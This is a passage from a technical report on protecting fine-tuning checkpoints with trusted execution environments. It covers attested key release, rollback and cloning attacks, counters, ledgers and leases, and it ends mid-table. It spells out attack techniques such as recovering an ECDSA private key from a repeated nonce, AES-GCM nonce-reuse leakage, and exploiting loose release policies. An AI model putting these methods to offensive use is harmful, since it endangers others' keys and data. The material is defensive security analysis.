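The nonce shows that the report is new. Without it, an attacker who had stolen an old VM's private key could resubmit that VM's report and decrypt the reply. The report has to include the public key because the host carries the messages and could otherwise forward B's genuine report with a public key of its own. zkSecurity (2025), which audited part of a system called dstack, describes the same attack on TLS certificates, in which an attacker reuses a valid report in a new certificate for a different key.

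B must also check that it has reached the right service. A fake service can't supply the key to an existing checkpoint, but at the start of a run it could give the job a data key that the attacker knows. Calimero Network is a small project that uses dstack, and its software verifies the key service's attestation report before requesting a storage key.

Products differ in how fresh the evidence has to be. In the key release Microsoft describes for Azure, a separate attestation service checks the VM's report and issues a token valid for eight hours. The client can include a nonce, but Microsoft's sample script leaves it out. Copying the token doesn't reveal the key, because Azure encrypts the key to the VM that obtained the token. However, the token may describe the VM as it was up to eight hours earlier. Google Cloud tells customers who run their own services to check both the nonce and the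 token's "audience", which names the intended recipient. The audience check keeps one recipient from reusing the token at another service.

### Does the master key leave the service?

On Azure, the release operation exports the hardware-protected master key, encrypted so that only the attested VM can open it. Microsoft's example uses an RSA key, and a VM that receives the private key can unwrap every data key the company has ever wrapped under it. The company should therefore create a separate master key for each run.

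AWS keeps the master key inside its key service. When a TEE asks for a new data key and supplies an attestation document, AWS encrypts the data key to the public key in that document. After a restart, the job sends AWS the wrapped data key and a new attestation document to have the key decrypted. AWS can refuse any such request and logs the measurement with each one, so the company can see which software asked for a key. AWS first offered this for its Nitro enclaves and says it has extended similar attestation to whole virtual machines.

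One practical advantage of Azure's approach is that, with an RSA master key, the training job needs only the public key to wrap new data keys, so it can keep writing checkpoints when the key service is down. With AWS, the job could request one data key at the start of each segment and use it to protect the keys for that segment's checkpoints. In both cases, an outage delays a restart but doesn't have to interrupt training.

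Neither service can take back a key it has released. The company can withdraw A's permission, but this only stops future releases. B should therefore encrypt its checkpoints under a new data key that A has never held.

### Who should hold the master key?

The company could keep the master key in its own hardware security module and run the release service itself. The provider then has no access to the key, but the company has to keep the service available at all hours. If the provider reclaims A on a Saturday night and the service is offline, the job waits until someone repairs the service.

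A cloud key service is easier to run and probably more reliable. But if the same provider supplies the machine, the attestation service and the key service, the company must again trust the provider, which it used a TEE to avoid. The company could use a key service from a different provider, or split the master key between two services so that neither could decrypt a checkpoint alone. If it splits the key, though, an outage at either service would block a restart.

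The release service can also run inside a TEE. The company then checks the service's code by attestation and doesn't have to trust whoever operates the machine. But the service's own keys have to survive a restart too.

### Services that run inside TEEs

*ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) is designed to let the owner of an SGX application go offline. Normally the owner must attest each new enclave before sending it secrets, so the cloud can't start replacements alone. In ReplicaTEE, the owner attests a provisioning service once and gives it the application's key and measurement, along with the maximum number of enclaves that may run at once. When the cloud starts a new enclave, the service attests it, checks the limit and sends the key.

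The key comes with a lease, and the enclave must stop working when the lease ends unless the service renews it. This rule is needed because the service can't distinguish an enclave that has stopped from one whose messages the host is blocking. Starting an enclave this way took about 270 milliseconds, including 260 for attestation, not counting communication with Intel's attestation service.

*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) starts from a case in which one company supplied a machine-learning training program and another supplied the data. Each wanted to keep what it supplied secret from the other, and the software company also wanted to limit how many models its customer could train. The paper's service, PALÆMON, keeps a policy for each application containing the permitted measurements and machines, the command-line arguments and the key to the application's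 files. A board of stakeholders must approve any access to the policy, and some members can have a veto. PALÆMON attests an application in about 15 milliseconds, compared with 280 or more through Intel's service at the time.

Like the fine-tuning job, the software that dstack supports runs in a confidential VM. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a key service that derives each application's keys from a root key and the application's identifier, so any machine running an approved version can get the same keys. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) can hold the list of approved versions so that anyone can inspect changes to it, though Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes the contract as optional. dstack can also generate keys locally without a key service, but other VMs can't obtain those keys.

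By default, dstack's application identifier is a hash of the first configuration file. zkSecurity notes that later updates don't change it, so a corrected training image can still get the old keys once the company approves it. The disk key also depends on an instance identifier that comes from a random seed. If B starts with a new seed, it gets a different disk key and can't open A's disk. The company has to give B the old seed, switch instance identifiers off, or protect its checkpoints with a key that depends only on the application.

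Another approach is to record keys in a ledger-backed store instead of deriving them. LSKV (Jeffery, Howard and colleagues, 2024) keeps copies of its data in several SGX enclaves and records every change in an encrypted ledger. It uses Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which also underlies Azure Confidential Ledger (*Confidential Consortium Framework*, 2023).

LSKV lets any client with a valid certificate read or change any entry, so the company would have to put an attestation check in front of it before using it to release checkpoint keys. LSKV also acknowledges a write before a majority of its nodes have committed it. A job that stores a data key there should wait for the commit before deleting the previous checkpoint. Otherwise, a failure before the commit could lose the key and leave the job with only a checkpoint it can't decrypt.

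### When the key service itself restarts

PALÆMON seals its own keys to the chip it runs on. At start-up, it compares a version number in its database with a hardware counter. The two match after an orderly shutdown. After a crash they differ, and PALÆMON does not start. Gregor and colleagues chose to treat a crash as an attack, and they expect users to switch to another instance after an unplanned outage. They leave the transfer of an instance's keys to existing migration methods. A company using PALÆMON should therefore supply its own master key and keep a copy elsewhere, instead of letting PALÆMON generate the only one.

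ReplicaTEE spreads its service over several enclaves. If the leading enclave stops responding, another takes over using records in a separate storage system, which has 2f + 1 nodes and still works if f of them are malicious. Soriente and colleagues say a restarted enclave can read its state from this storage. However, they encrypt the stored data with keys derived from a group key that all the enclaves share, and they don't explain how an enclave that has lost the group key gets it back. A surviving enclave could presumably supply it after attestation. If all the enclaves failed together, the application keys might be unrecoverable.

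In dstack's simpler mode, the first node generates the root key and sends a copy to each additional node after checking that node's attestation report. The service survives as long as one node keeps running. But an attacker who breaks into any node gets the root key and can derive every application's keys. The other mode uses Shamir's secret sharing, which divides the root key so that any t nodes together can use it and t − 1 nodes learn nothing about it. The service then tolerates some compromised nodes, but it can't recover if fewer than t shares survive.

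If the root key may have leaked, dstack can generate a new one and keep both valid for a period while applications re-encrypt their data. If the attacker never obtained the training job's data key, the job only has to wrap that key again. Otherwise it has to re-encrypt the checkpoint, and any copy the attacker already has stays readable.

LSKV keeps working while a majority of its nodes are running, since each holds the committed data in memory. CCF also has a procedure for losing that majority. Microsoft explains that the service encrypts its ledger with a ledger secret, encrypts that secret with a wrapping key, and splits the wrapping key into shares for its members. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* describes what happens next:

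1. The operators start a new network and restore the public part of the ledger.
2. The members vote on a proposal that names both the old and the new service identity.
3. Enough members decrypt their shares and submit them.
4. The nodes restore the private part of the ledger and then accept new transactions.

This is the only one of the four designs that documents how to recover after all its machines have failed. Recovery requires a threshold of members to take part, so if the threshold is two of three and two are on holiday, the training job can't restart. The service has a new identity after recovery, so the job needs a way to verify the new certificate before trusting it.

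### Whom does the company still have to trust?

Every service in the table depends on its TEE hardware and on its code being correct. The last column lists the people or machines the company must also trust.

| Service | One machine fails | All machines fail | Further trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALÆMON | Another instance needs its own copy of the secrets | The owner needs a copy | Enough honest members on the policy board |
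| ReplicaTEE | Another enclave takes over | Recovery not explained | A majority of the storage nodes |
| dstack, copied root key | Another node has the root key | Root key lost | Whoever approves code versions |
| dstack, divided root key | Works if t nodes remain | Root key lost | Fewer than t compromised nodes, and whoever approves code versions |
| LSKV | Works if a majority remain | Members' shares restore the ledger | The members who govern the service |

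Default settings can weaken these protections. LSKV's designers trust its governors only as a group, but the rules they supply let one governor act alone, so a company that relies on group control has to change those rules. With dstack, a company that approves its own code versions avoids trusting anyone else, but then someone who steals its approval key can admit malicious code.

No one has published a test of any of these services with a restarted training job. zkSecurity reviewed dstack's attestation libraries and VM images, but its list of reviewed components doesn't include the key service.

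### What should the policy require?

A release policy is a list of conditions on the attestation report. Each condition excludes some attackers, and most of them can also exclude a legitimate restart:

| Condition | What it admits | Possible problem after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine confidential VM | Any software in a TEE | An unrelated job can get the key |
| Exact image | One build of the software | A bug fix requires a new policy |
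| Image signed by the company | Every build with that signature | Unrelated or outdated builds may qualify |
| Minimum security version | Patched firmware or software | The available machine may be too old |
| Identifier of one VM | Only that VM | A new VM on B has a different identifier |
| Run identifier | Jobs with that run's settings | The VM has to enforce the settings |
| Expiry date | Requests before that date | A delayed restart fails |
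| Maximum number of instances | A limited number at once | B may have to wait for A's lease to end |

Choosing whether to release a key to one exact image or to any image signed with a given key involves the same trade-off as in sealing. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* shows a policy that releases a key only to an enclave with a given image hash and denies any request without a valid attestation document. Google Cloud also lets a policy accept any image signed with a given key. A company that relies on signatures should use a separate signing key for training images. Otherwise, a debugging tool signed with the same key could also obtain the checkpoint key.

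A company should test its key release policy on machines that ought to fail as well as on one that ought to pass, because Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. Microsoft states in its release guide that policies can only test whether two values are equal, but its *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a policy that requires a security version greater than 1. If only equality works, the company has to list every acceptable version. Another example is described as accepting either a given developer or a given enclave, but its code requires both.

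The VM identifier, which Microsoft says is unique across Azure, suits a VM that restarts with the same identity. If the job moves to a newly created VM, the company has to approve that VM by adding its identifier by hand. That may be acceptable for one fine-tuning job with two restarts, but not for a large job that loses a machine every few hours.

### How a loose policy lets in the wrong job

Suppose the company uses one image for all its fine-tuning jobs, and the image reads its settings from a file. The policy requires a genuine confidential VM and the exact image. A contractor is allowed to start jobs but not to see the model trained on the customer records. The contractor launches the same image with settings that use this model's checkpoint as the starting point, send the output to the contractor's storage and turn off encryption of the final model. The VM's report satisfies the policy,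 so the service releases the key and the image exports the model.

The TEE has worked correctly throughout. The fault is in the policy, which checks which program is running but not the settings it was given. To prevent this, the company can put a hash of the run's settings in the attestation report and require that hash before releasing the run's key. Microsoft does this for containers by checking the report's host-data field, which holds a hash of the container configuration.

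The host chooses the value of that field, so the software inside the VM also has to compare it with the settings it receives. dstack does this at start-up, and set-up fails if the report contains a configuration hash that doesn't match the configuration. A dishonest host that gives the right hash must therefore also give the right settings, which run the intended job, or the VM will stop before it gets a key.

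Other gaps are easy to miss:

- **Any compliant VM.** The policy in Microsoft's step-by-step guide accepts any compliant Azure VM with SEV-SNP and doesn't mention the workload. Only the account permissions then keep other VMs out. The sample also leaves the policy open to later changes.
- **Debug images.** NCC Group (2025) reviewed Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers in confidential VMs. A policy that omits one check, for the word "STABLE" in the token, could let a workload on a debug image reach resources at AWS.
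- **Changed commands.** The operator may be able to run an approved container with a different command or different environment variables. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists conditions that rule this out.
- **Commands from the host.** In Confidential Containers, the host can send requests to an agent inside the VM. NVIDIA advises customers to restrict these requests with a separate policy and to include that policy in what the VM attests.

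For the fine-tuning job, the policy should also require a valid report from the GPU. Otherwise, B's VM could satisfy the policy and then load the decrypted checkpoint onto a GPU without memory protection.

### Encrypting a checkpoint across 512 GPUs

The following figures for a larger job are illustrative, because no published test covers a confidential training run of this size. They assume a model with 70 billion parameters, 14 bytes of saved state per parameter, and 64 servers with eight GPUs each.

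70,000,000,000 × 14 bytes = 980 GB

980 GB ÷ 512 ≈ 1.9 GB per shard

Each GPU's share of the checkpoint, called a shard, becomes a separate encrypted file. The cipher AES-GCM can encrypt at most 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or about 68.7 GB, in one message. A 1.9 GB shard fits in one message, but the whole checkpoint would need at least 15.

Smaller messages are still better. AES-GCM adds an authentication tag to each message, and a server shouldn't use any of the message's data until it has checked the tag. If the job divides each shard into chunks of 64 MiB, a shard has 29 chunks and the checkpoint has 14,848. A server can then check and load the chunks in parallel, and if one is damaged, it can fetch that chunk again instead of the whole shard.

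Each chunk needs a nonce, in this case a 96-bit value that the job must never use twice under the same key. Reuse can reveal relationships between the two plaintexts and let an attacker forge data. The job can avoid it by creating a new random key for each checkpoint and deriving the shard keys from that:

shard key = KDF(checkpoint key, shard number)

Within a shard, the chunk number can serve as the nonce. The job should also authenticate the run, step, shard and chunk numbers with each chunk, so that the host can't put a genuine chunk in the wrong place. The manifest, an authenticated list of all 512 shards, prevents the host from combining shards from different steps, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint is the latest.

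Deriving the keys from a permanent run key and the step number would be dangerous. Suppose the job saves a checkpoint at step 10,000, crashes, and resumes from step 9,500. When it reaches step 10,000 again, it derives the same keys and uses the same nonces. Small differences in GPU arithmetic can make the weights differ from the first time, so the job would encrypt different data with the same key and nonce.

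Using one key with random nonces for the whole run would also stay within the usual limit of 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) per key. A run that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes for 30 days produces 1,440 checkpoints and about 21.4 million chunks, or 0.5% of that limit. The reason to use separate keys is to limit what a stolen key reveals.

Encryption should take little time. If one processor core encrypts 2 GB per second, which is a cautious assumption for a current server, it finishes a shard in about one second. All 512 shards can proceed at once with one core each, while a single core would need about eight minutes for the whole checkpoint. Sending the data takes longer:

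| Step, for one server with eight shards (15.3 GB) | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from GPUs to the VM | 10 GB/s per GPU | 0.2 s |
| Encrypt | 2 GB/s per core, eight cores | 1 s |
| Send to storage | 25 Gbit/s per server | 5 s |

These steps can overlap, and the GPUs can resume training once they have copied their state to the VM's memory. Even if encryption paused training for one second every 30 minutes, it would add less than 0.1% to the training time. Releasing the keys is also quick. ReplicaTEE handled up to 85 enclaves per second in its smallest configuration, so a similar service could admit 64 servers in under a second, though attesting a VM and eight GPUs may take longer than attesting an SGX enclave.

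### When machines join or leave

The company can have every server request its keys from the release service. Alternatively, one server can act as coordinator. It obtains the checkpoint key, attests the other servers and sends them their shard keys. This reduces outside requests and lets the other servers keep running for a while if the release service fails. But the coordinator can decrypt everything, and if it crashes, its successor has to request the checkpoint key from the release service again.

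If each server receives only its own eight shard keys, an attacker who steals them can decrypt only eight of the 512 files. However, in a common form of sharded training, each GPU temporarily gathers the full weights of one layer at a time, so an attacker inside one server could still collect the whole model during a training step. Separate keys would then mainly protect the optimizer state, along with checkpoints saved when the attacker had no access.

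Suppose the provider reclaims one of the 64 servers. A replacement joins as follows:

1. The remaining servers stop and agree on the last complete checkpoint.
2. The replacement attests its VM and its eight GPUs, and shows that it has the right image and run settings.
3. It receives the keys for the missing server's eight shards.
4. The servers set up new encrypted connections that exclude the old server.
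5. The job resumes and creates a new key for its next checkpoint.

The old server may still hold the keys to earlier shards, and nobody can force it to erase them. Step 5 only prevents it from reading later shards.

If no replacement is available, the job can continue on 63 servers with 504 GPUs. Each new shard is then about 1.94 GB. If the job divides the saved state evenly and keeps it in the same order, each new shard overlaps two old ones, so each GPU needs data from two files. The coordinator has to release more keys than before, and a policy that ties each key permanently to one server would prevent this restart.

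Limits on the number of instances cause a different delay. With a limit of 64 servers and ten-minute leases, the replacement may have to wait ten minutes for the old server's lease to end, leaving the other 504 GPUs idle and wasting 84 GPU-hours. ReplicaTEE's published procedure can make the wait longer because it renews leases without checking that an enclave still responds, so the lost server keeps its place until the cloud reports the loss.

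Setting the limit to 65 would avoid most of these waits, but would also let the provider run one unrecorded server at any time. That server couldn't continue the training run alone at normal speed, but it could decrypt any shard whose key it received. For the fine-tuning job on one machine, a limit of two would be worse, because the provider could run two complete copies. A short lease and a limit of one suit that job better, even if B sometimes has to wait a few minutes.

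## How can a job tell that its checkpoint is the latest and that no copy is running?

Once machine B has the checkpoint key, it can open every checkpoint protected by that key, including old ones. Encryption and signatures let B check who produced a file and that nobody has altered it, but not whether a newer file exists. If machine A saves checkpoint 40 and then checkpoint 41, the provider, which controls the storage, can hide 41 and give B only 40. B can't tell from checkpoint 40 that a newer one exists, because saving 41 doesn't change 40, and the number inside the file only identifies that checkpoint.

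Copies are just as hard to recognise. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) points out that two SGX enclaves running the same program on one chip get the same sealing key, and that SGX cannot tell them apart. SEV-SNP's random VM identifiers don't show how many other VMs are running.

### Rollback and cloning

A host can create a fork by returning a program to an old state or by cloning it, which means starting another instance of the same program. The diagram adapts an example from Wilde and colleagues to training, where each batch of data changes the state s:

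```
Normal run   s0 --batch 1--> s1 --batch 2--> s2

Rollback     s0 --batch 1--> s1    host stops the job
             s0 --batch 2--> s2'   host restarts it from s0

Cloning      s0 --batch 1--> s1    instance on machine B
             s0 --batch 2--> s1'   instance on machine C
```

After the rollback, the model has lost what it learned from batch 1. In the cloning case, s0 was the latest state when both instances started, so a check that only rejects outdated checkpoints would let both run.

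Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine TEEs with blockchains and found new cloning attacks on three production systems: Ten, Phala and the Secret Network. On Phala, the host could run two instances with the same code and address and choose which one answered a request. The attack on the Secret Network worked despite anti-rollback measures that other researchers had proposed.

Even a program that saves no state, and so can't be rolled back, is vulnerable to cloning. If its result depends on chance, the host can start many instances and keep the result it likes best. A dishonest operator could likewise start ten clones of a training job with different random seeds and present the best model as the product of a single run.

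### Hardware counters, and firmware that could replace them

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that only early versions of SGX included the trusted counters that enclaves used to detect rollback, and that TDX and SEV have none. A confidential VM has to use a TPM chip, a hardware security module or a counter service on the network instead.

Hardware counters are practical for training jobs, although researchers often object that they are slow. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen et al., 2026) reports that a TPM counter takes about 97 milliseconds to update and 35 to read, and withstands only a limited number of writes. These limits rule it out for a busy database, but a training job that saves every 30 minutes needs only 1,440 updates a month. The job can use one counter for the whole checkpoint because the manifest already covers all the shards.

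The more serious problem for training is that the counter stays on machine A. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues note in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) that an administrator would have to read the last value on A and set it on B, which is impossible if A is unreachable. The 2018 SGX design that moves counter values as offsets also needs A to be working.

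Trusted firmware could provide both a counter and a limit on clones. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* presents Keyfort, a toolkit that adds both to the firmware of small RISC-V processors. The firmware counts the running enclaves with a given measurement and does not start more than a set number (one by default). The attestation report includes this limit, so an outsider can check it.

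Keyfort's counters added 0.88 to 1.63% to the time to read or write a 16-byte state and less than 0.01% for 1 MB, the largest state tested. They need storage that the host can't roll back, or a reboot could return them to old values. The limit on running copies also covers only one machine's enclaves. It would stop a second copy on machine A but not one on machine B, because B's firmware has no record of what A is running.

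### Counters kept by a group of TEEs

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) proposed that several processors protect one another against rollback. In this kind of scheme, TEEs on other machines store the job's latest counter value, so the value can survive the loss of A. Suppose five TEEs take part, and each write or read needs replies from three. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so at least one TEE that replies to B took part in the latest write.

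The members keep these values in memory, and a member that restarts may come back with an old value or none. If the provider can restart enough members, the group may lose its record of which checkpoint is the latest. *Nimble* lists ROTE as not letting restarted members rejoin or the membership change. This is a serious limitation in a cloud, where providers regularly replace machines.

### History kept by the clients

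The parties that use a program can also remember its history themselves. In LCM, the system that Brandenburger and colleagues designed, the program numbers each operation and adds it to a chain of hashes:

new hash = hash(old hash ‖ operation ‖ number ‖ client)

Each client stores the number and hash from the latest reply it received and sends them with its next request. The enclave compares them with its own record for that client. If the host has restored an older state, the two don't match and the enclave halts.

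The host can still connect two clients to different copies. The clients' histories then differ permanently, which they can discover by comparing hashes over another channel, such as email. Each reply also includes the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients is known to have seen. If this number stops rising, a client may have been cut off from the others.

LCM needs no special hardware, but it assumes that all clients are honest and keep their records safe. An enclave can restart without losing protection because the clients keep a record of its history. When a client receives no reply, it repeats the request and marks it as a retry, so that the enclave doesn't treat a crash as an attack.

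The company could use the same idea by recording the number and hash of each checkpoint on its own computer, which would reveal a rollback when B restarts. This works less well against clones, because LCM was built for programs that change state when a client sends a request. A training job makes progress without requests, so a clone that never contacts the company could train unnoticed.

### An append-only ledger

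Nimble, a service built by Angel and colleagues, keeps an append-only ledger for each application. The provider stores the ledgers in ordinary, untrusted storage. Small programs called endorsers run in TEEs and keep only the newest entry of each ledger in protected memory.

To find the latest checkpoint, B sends a fresh random number. The endorsers sign this number together with the newest entry, and B accepts the entry if a majority have signed it. To add an entry, the job states the position it expects the entry to take, and the endorsers reject the request if another entry is already there.

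An endorser that crashes loses its memory, so the provider replaces it instead of restoring it. A majority of the old endorsers sign their final state and erase their signing keys. The new endorsers check these signatures before they start work. Replacing a set of three took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.14 seconds with a million, and the service processed no requests during the replacement. If a majority of endorsers fail before the provider can replace them, Nimble must either stop working or lose its guarantee against rollback.

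The endorsers and the code that checks their signatures total about 2,300 lines, compared with 55,500 for the Confidential Consortium Framework. Angel and colleagues could therefore prove the core protocol safe with a program verifier. Customers still have to trust the TEEs, and if the endorsers and the training job use the same hardware, one flaw could break both.

| Defence | Whom or what the job trusts | Cost | What happens after a restart |
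|---|---|---|---|
| TPM counter | The chip | About 97 ms per update | The value survives, but only on that machine |
| ROTE | Enough of the other TEEs | Usually one or two extra network rounds for this type of counter | Restarted members can't rejoin, according to Angel and colleagues |
| LCM | All the clients | 2 to 28% lower throughput than SGX alone | The enclave recovers, and clients need their saved records |
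| Nimble | A majority of the endorsers | Typically under 2.5 ms per entry with in-memory storage, 30 to 40 ms with Azure Table | New endorsers replace the old ones if a majority survives to hand over |

Any of these overheads would be negligible for a job that saves every half hour. Nimble fits the fine-tuning job best because it works when A has disappeared and doesn't depend on the company's own computers.

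### Faster recovery for the service's own members

Replacing a failed member can be slow in services that keep more data on each machine. Liu and colleagues' system, Chimera, divides that data into two parts. A trusted counter protects a few small values, such as a member's last vote for a leader. The large log of transactions needs no counter, because a restarted member can rebuild it with help from the others.

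Liu and colleagues tested Chimera on 21 TDX machines, each with 5 GB of log data. A restarted member took 6.43 seconds to resume work, compared with 6.15 seconds without rollback protection and 117 seconds when it had to join as a new member. Chimera assumes that fewer than half of the members fail at once, and it doesn't address cloning.

A training job can divide its checkpoint in the same way, with the manifest's hash in the ledger and the hundreds of gigabytes of weights and optimizer state in ordinary storage. A Chimera member whose saved values are outdated can take its position from the counter and stop voting for a while, but a training job can't repair a mismatch this way because it can't reconstruct lost weights from a number.

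### What if the machine crashes while saving?

The job has to store a checkpoint and raise the counter, and the machine can crash between the two steps. Liu and colleagues explain why neither order is safe. Suppose the counter and the newest checkpoint are both at 40, and the job is about to save 41.

If the job raises the counter first, a crash can lock it out:

1. The job raises the counter to 41.
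2. The machine crashes before the job has stored checkpoint 41.
3. B finds counter 41 and checkpoint 40. A provider hiding checkpoint 41 would produce the same evidence, so B refuses to start.

If the job stores the checkpoint first, B may accept an old state:

1. The job stores a checkpoint numbered 41, and the machine crashes before the counter rises.
2. The job restarts from 40 and trains again. It stores a different checkpoint 41 and raises the counter to 41.
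3. At the next restart, the provider supplies the earlier version of 41. Its number matches the counter, so B accepts it.

Angel and colleagues solve this by recording a hash of the state as well as its number. The job first stores checkpoint 41 with its number and a signature. It then adds the checkpoint's hash to the ledger at position 41. After a crash, B compares the two:

| Newest ledger entry | Newest checkpoint in storage | What B does |
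|---|---|---|
| 41 | 41, with the same hash | Resumes from 41 |
| 40 | 41, with a valid signature | Adds the hash of 41 to the ledger, then resumes from 41 |
| 40 | 40, with the same hash | Resumes from 40 |
| 41 | 40, or a version of 41 with another hash | Refuses to start |

If B adds the same entry twice by mistake, the ledger accepts it only once, because both requests name position 41. The provider can still influence which version of checkpoint 41 enters the ledger by crashing the job and hiding its latest file, but it can't change that version afterwards. The job should therefore keep checkpoint 40 and publish nothing based on checkpoint 41 until it has the endorsers' signatures.

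Burke and colleagues borrow another remedy from an earlier system, Ariadne. After a crash, they raise the counter by two, for example from 40 to 42, so that no unfinished checkpoint numbered 41 can match it. This stops the provider from restoring one later, but it may also make a complete checkpoint unusable. A job that uses 512 GPUs and saves every 30 minutes could then have to repeat 256 GPU-hours of work.

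### When the operator wants an older checkpoint

Sometimes the loss, which measures the model's error, jumps during training and doesn't come down again. Operators then often return to a checkpoint from before the jump and skip some of the data or lower the learning rate. A rule that always rejects old checkpoints would stop them from doing this. The job therefore needs a rule that lets an authorised person choose an older checkpoint, but only openly.

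Rebound, the system that Burke and colleagues built, treats an authorised rollback as a new version. Suppose the loss jumps shortly before checkpoint 60, and the company wants to return to 52. Rebound creates version 61 with the contents of checkpoint 52 and records where they came from. Because the counter keeps rising, the job rejects the original record for 52 or 60 if the provider later supplies it as the current state.

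A trusted program called the reference monitor checks each request. It maintains a list of all versions, a list of named snapshots and a log of who did what and why. It combines the three into one hash and seals this with the counter value:

current record = hash(versions ‖ snapshots ‖ log)

Sealing them together prevents the provider from showing the company an old list of snapshots with a valid old seal, which might lead the company to choose a checkpoint it had since ruled out.

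The company can also mark a checkpoint as unusable without deleting the record that it existed. For example, if a customer withdrew consent after checkpoint 55, the company might no longer want to continue from any model trained on that customer's data. It would then have to mark every such checkpoint.

A dishonest employee with the right permissions can still order a rollback, but can't hide it from an auditor who checks the log. Rebound enforces whatever policy the company writes. For training, the policy could require two people to approve a rollback, and the log entry could include any change to the data order or learning rate. Without a record of those changes, an auditor would see that the run went back to checkpoint 52 but not why it then produced a different model.

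When Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases, it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones. Nobody has tested it on model checkpoints, although the monitor handles hashes and wouldn't have to process the weights.

### Random values that repeat after a restore

Even an authorised restore of an old checkpoint can expose data if it also restores the earlier state of the generator that makes keys and nonces, or a saved nonce counter for an old key.

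Suppose a restored counter makes the job encrypt two versions of its weights with the same AES-GCM key and nonce. In the formula, ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit:

ciphertext 1 ⊕ ciphertext 2 = weights 1 ⊕ weights 2

The provider has both ciphertexts, so it can see which bits of the weights changed. If it knows one set of weights, it can calculate the other. This is a danger in fine-tuning, which often starts from a model whose weights anyone can download.

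Some signature schemes fail even more badly. ECDSA, a widely used scheme, needs a secret random number k for each signature. If a restored generator produces the same k for two messages with hashes z₁ and z₂, both signatures contain the same value r, along with different values s₁ and s₂. Anyone can then calculate the private key d, working modulo the size of the signature group:

k = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂)

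d = (s₁k − z₁) ÷ r

Two signed log entries would be enough for an attacker to forge every later signature under that key.

A new random key for each checkpoint prevents nonce reuse only if the randomness is fresh. The randomness should come from the processor and not only from the host, which could give two clones the same values. For signatures, the job can use Ed25519 or deterministic ECDSA, which calculate each signature's secret number from the private key and the message, so two different messages get different secret numbers even after a restore.

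These measures work when the job starts and runs its own code. If the host could copy the whole memory of a running VM, both copies would continue with the same keys and generator state, and neither would detect that it had to change them. Live migration therefore needs a safeguard such as TDX's start token, which prevents both copies from running.

### Leases for a single active instance

A ledger detects a clone only when the clone tries to add an entry, which may be half an hour after it started. If the company wants to prevent the clone from running at all, it can use leases, which ReplicaTEE also uses. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) explains why it isn't enough for a server to ask instance A whether it is still running before approving instance B. If A doesn't answer, approving B could leave two instances running,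 but waiting for an answer could block the job forever.

With a lease, B can start once A's time has run out, even if nobody can reach A. The lease server has to allow for errors in the clocks and for the time between A's checks:

earliest start for B = end of A's lease + 2 × largest clock error + interval between checks

With a clock error of up to half a second and a check every second, B has to wait two seconds after A's lease ends. A short lease gets the job running again sooner, but a brief network fault can then stop a healthy instance.

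The system by Fernandez and colleagues runs on SGX and checks the lease at least once a second, as well as whenever the application makes a call that could send data out of the enclave. An instance that has lost its lease therefore can't send out its results. In their tests, the complete protection slowed a MariaDB database by less than 12%.

The lease server needs protection from rollback and cloning too, or the provider could grant the same lease twice. Fernandez and colleagues keep the leases in a replicated database on designated machines with hardware counters. Counters tied to specific machines work here because the database, unlike the training job, doesn't have to move.

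Leases also need a clock that the provider can't slow down, and Fernandez and colleagues don't cover its design. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle* says that TDX includes a trusted timer, while SGX lost its own in 2020. The SGX system relies on a special runtime inside each enclave to enforce the lease, so a confidential VM would still need software to do this. The training program could check the lease before each save and each signature, but the provider could pause the VM just after a check and resume it once the lease had ended. The program might then complete one more save or signature before its next check.

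The ledger can detect a late save. Before B starts training, it adds an entry stating which checkpoint it is resuming from. If A then resumes and tries to record its next checkpoint, the endorsers reject A's entry because B's entry already occupies that position. The same happens to a machine C that tries to claim the checkpoint at the same moment as B. If B crashes after making its claim, a replacement can add a new claim at the next position once B's lease has ended. The training software must stop if its entry is rejected or it receives no response, because a provider could otherwise keep a clone running by cutting it off from the endorsers.

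## How can a verifier see that signing keys in successive segments belong to one run?

A ledger can show machine B which checkpoint is newest and stop another machine from claiming it. But an outside verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or a customer of the company, took no part in that exchange. The verifier later receives the finished model and a set of signatures, and has to work out from the records whether A and B worked on the same run.

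### The claim to be proved

The verifier needs evidence of two things for every segment:

1. An approved TEE created or received the segment's workload signing key.
2. The segment started from the last checkpoint that its predecessor signed.

The first segment has no predecessor, so it must start from a state the verifier already knows, such as a published base model. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) give their verifier the initial weights and optimizer state, and the verifier checks that each recorded state follows from the one before.

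A verifier needs separate evidence for each half of the claim. Two unrelated jobs can both create their keys inside approved TEEs, and someone who copies A's checkpoint to an ordinary computer can continue from the right state with a key that no TEE has ever protected.

### Why the same public key is not enough

Suppose all the signatures from A and B verify under one public key. This shows that every signer had the same private key, but the records could still come from something other than one continuous run:

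- The provider gave B the checkpoint from the first day, and B signed its later work with the correct key.
- Machines B and C both received the key and trained separate models.
- Somebody extracted the key from A and is signing on a computer with no protection.
- A key service with a loose policy gave the key to another job that uses the same image.

A's attestation report describes A only at the time the report was made, so it doesn't rule out that the key was stolen later. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with encrypted connections. An attacker who extracts a connection's key from a TEE can send invented training updates that seem to come from the attested machine.

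The verifier needs a signed link between successive segments, whether they use one key or several. A change of key does not show that the run was broken.

### Five ways to handle the signing key

| Design | Evidence for the verifier | If the machine crashes | If a key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one key | One public key and a report from each machine | The key is lost unless a copy exists elsewhere | The thief can sign for the whole run |
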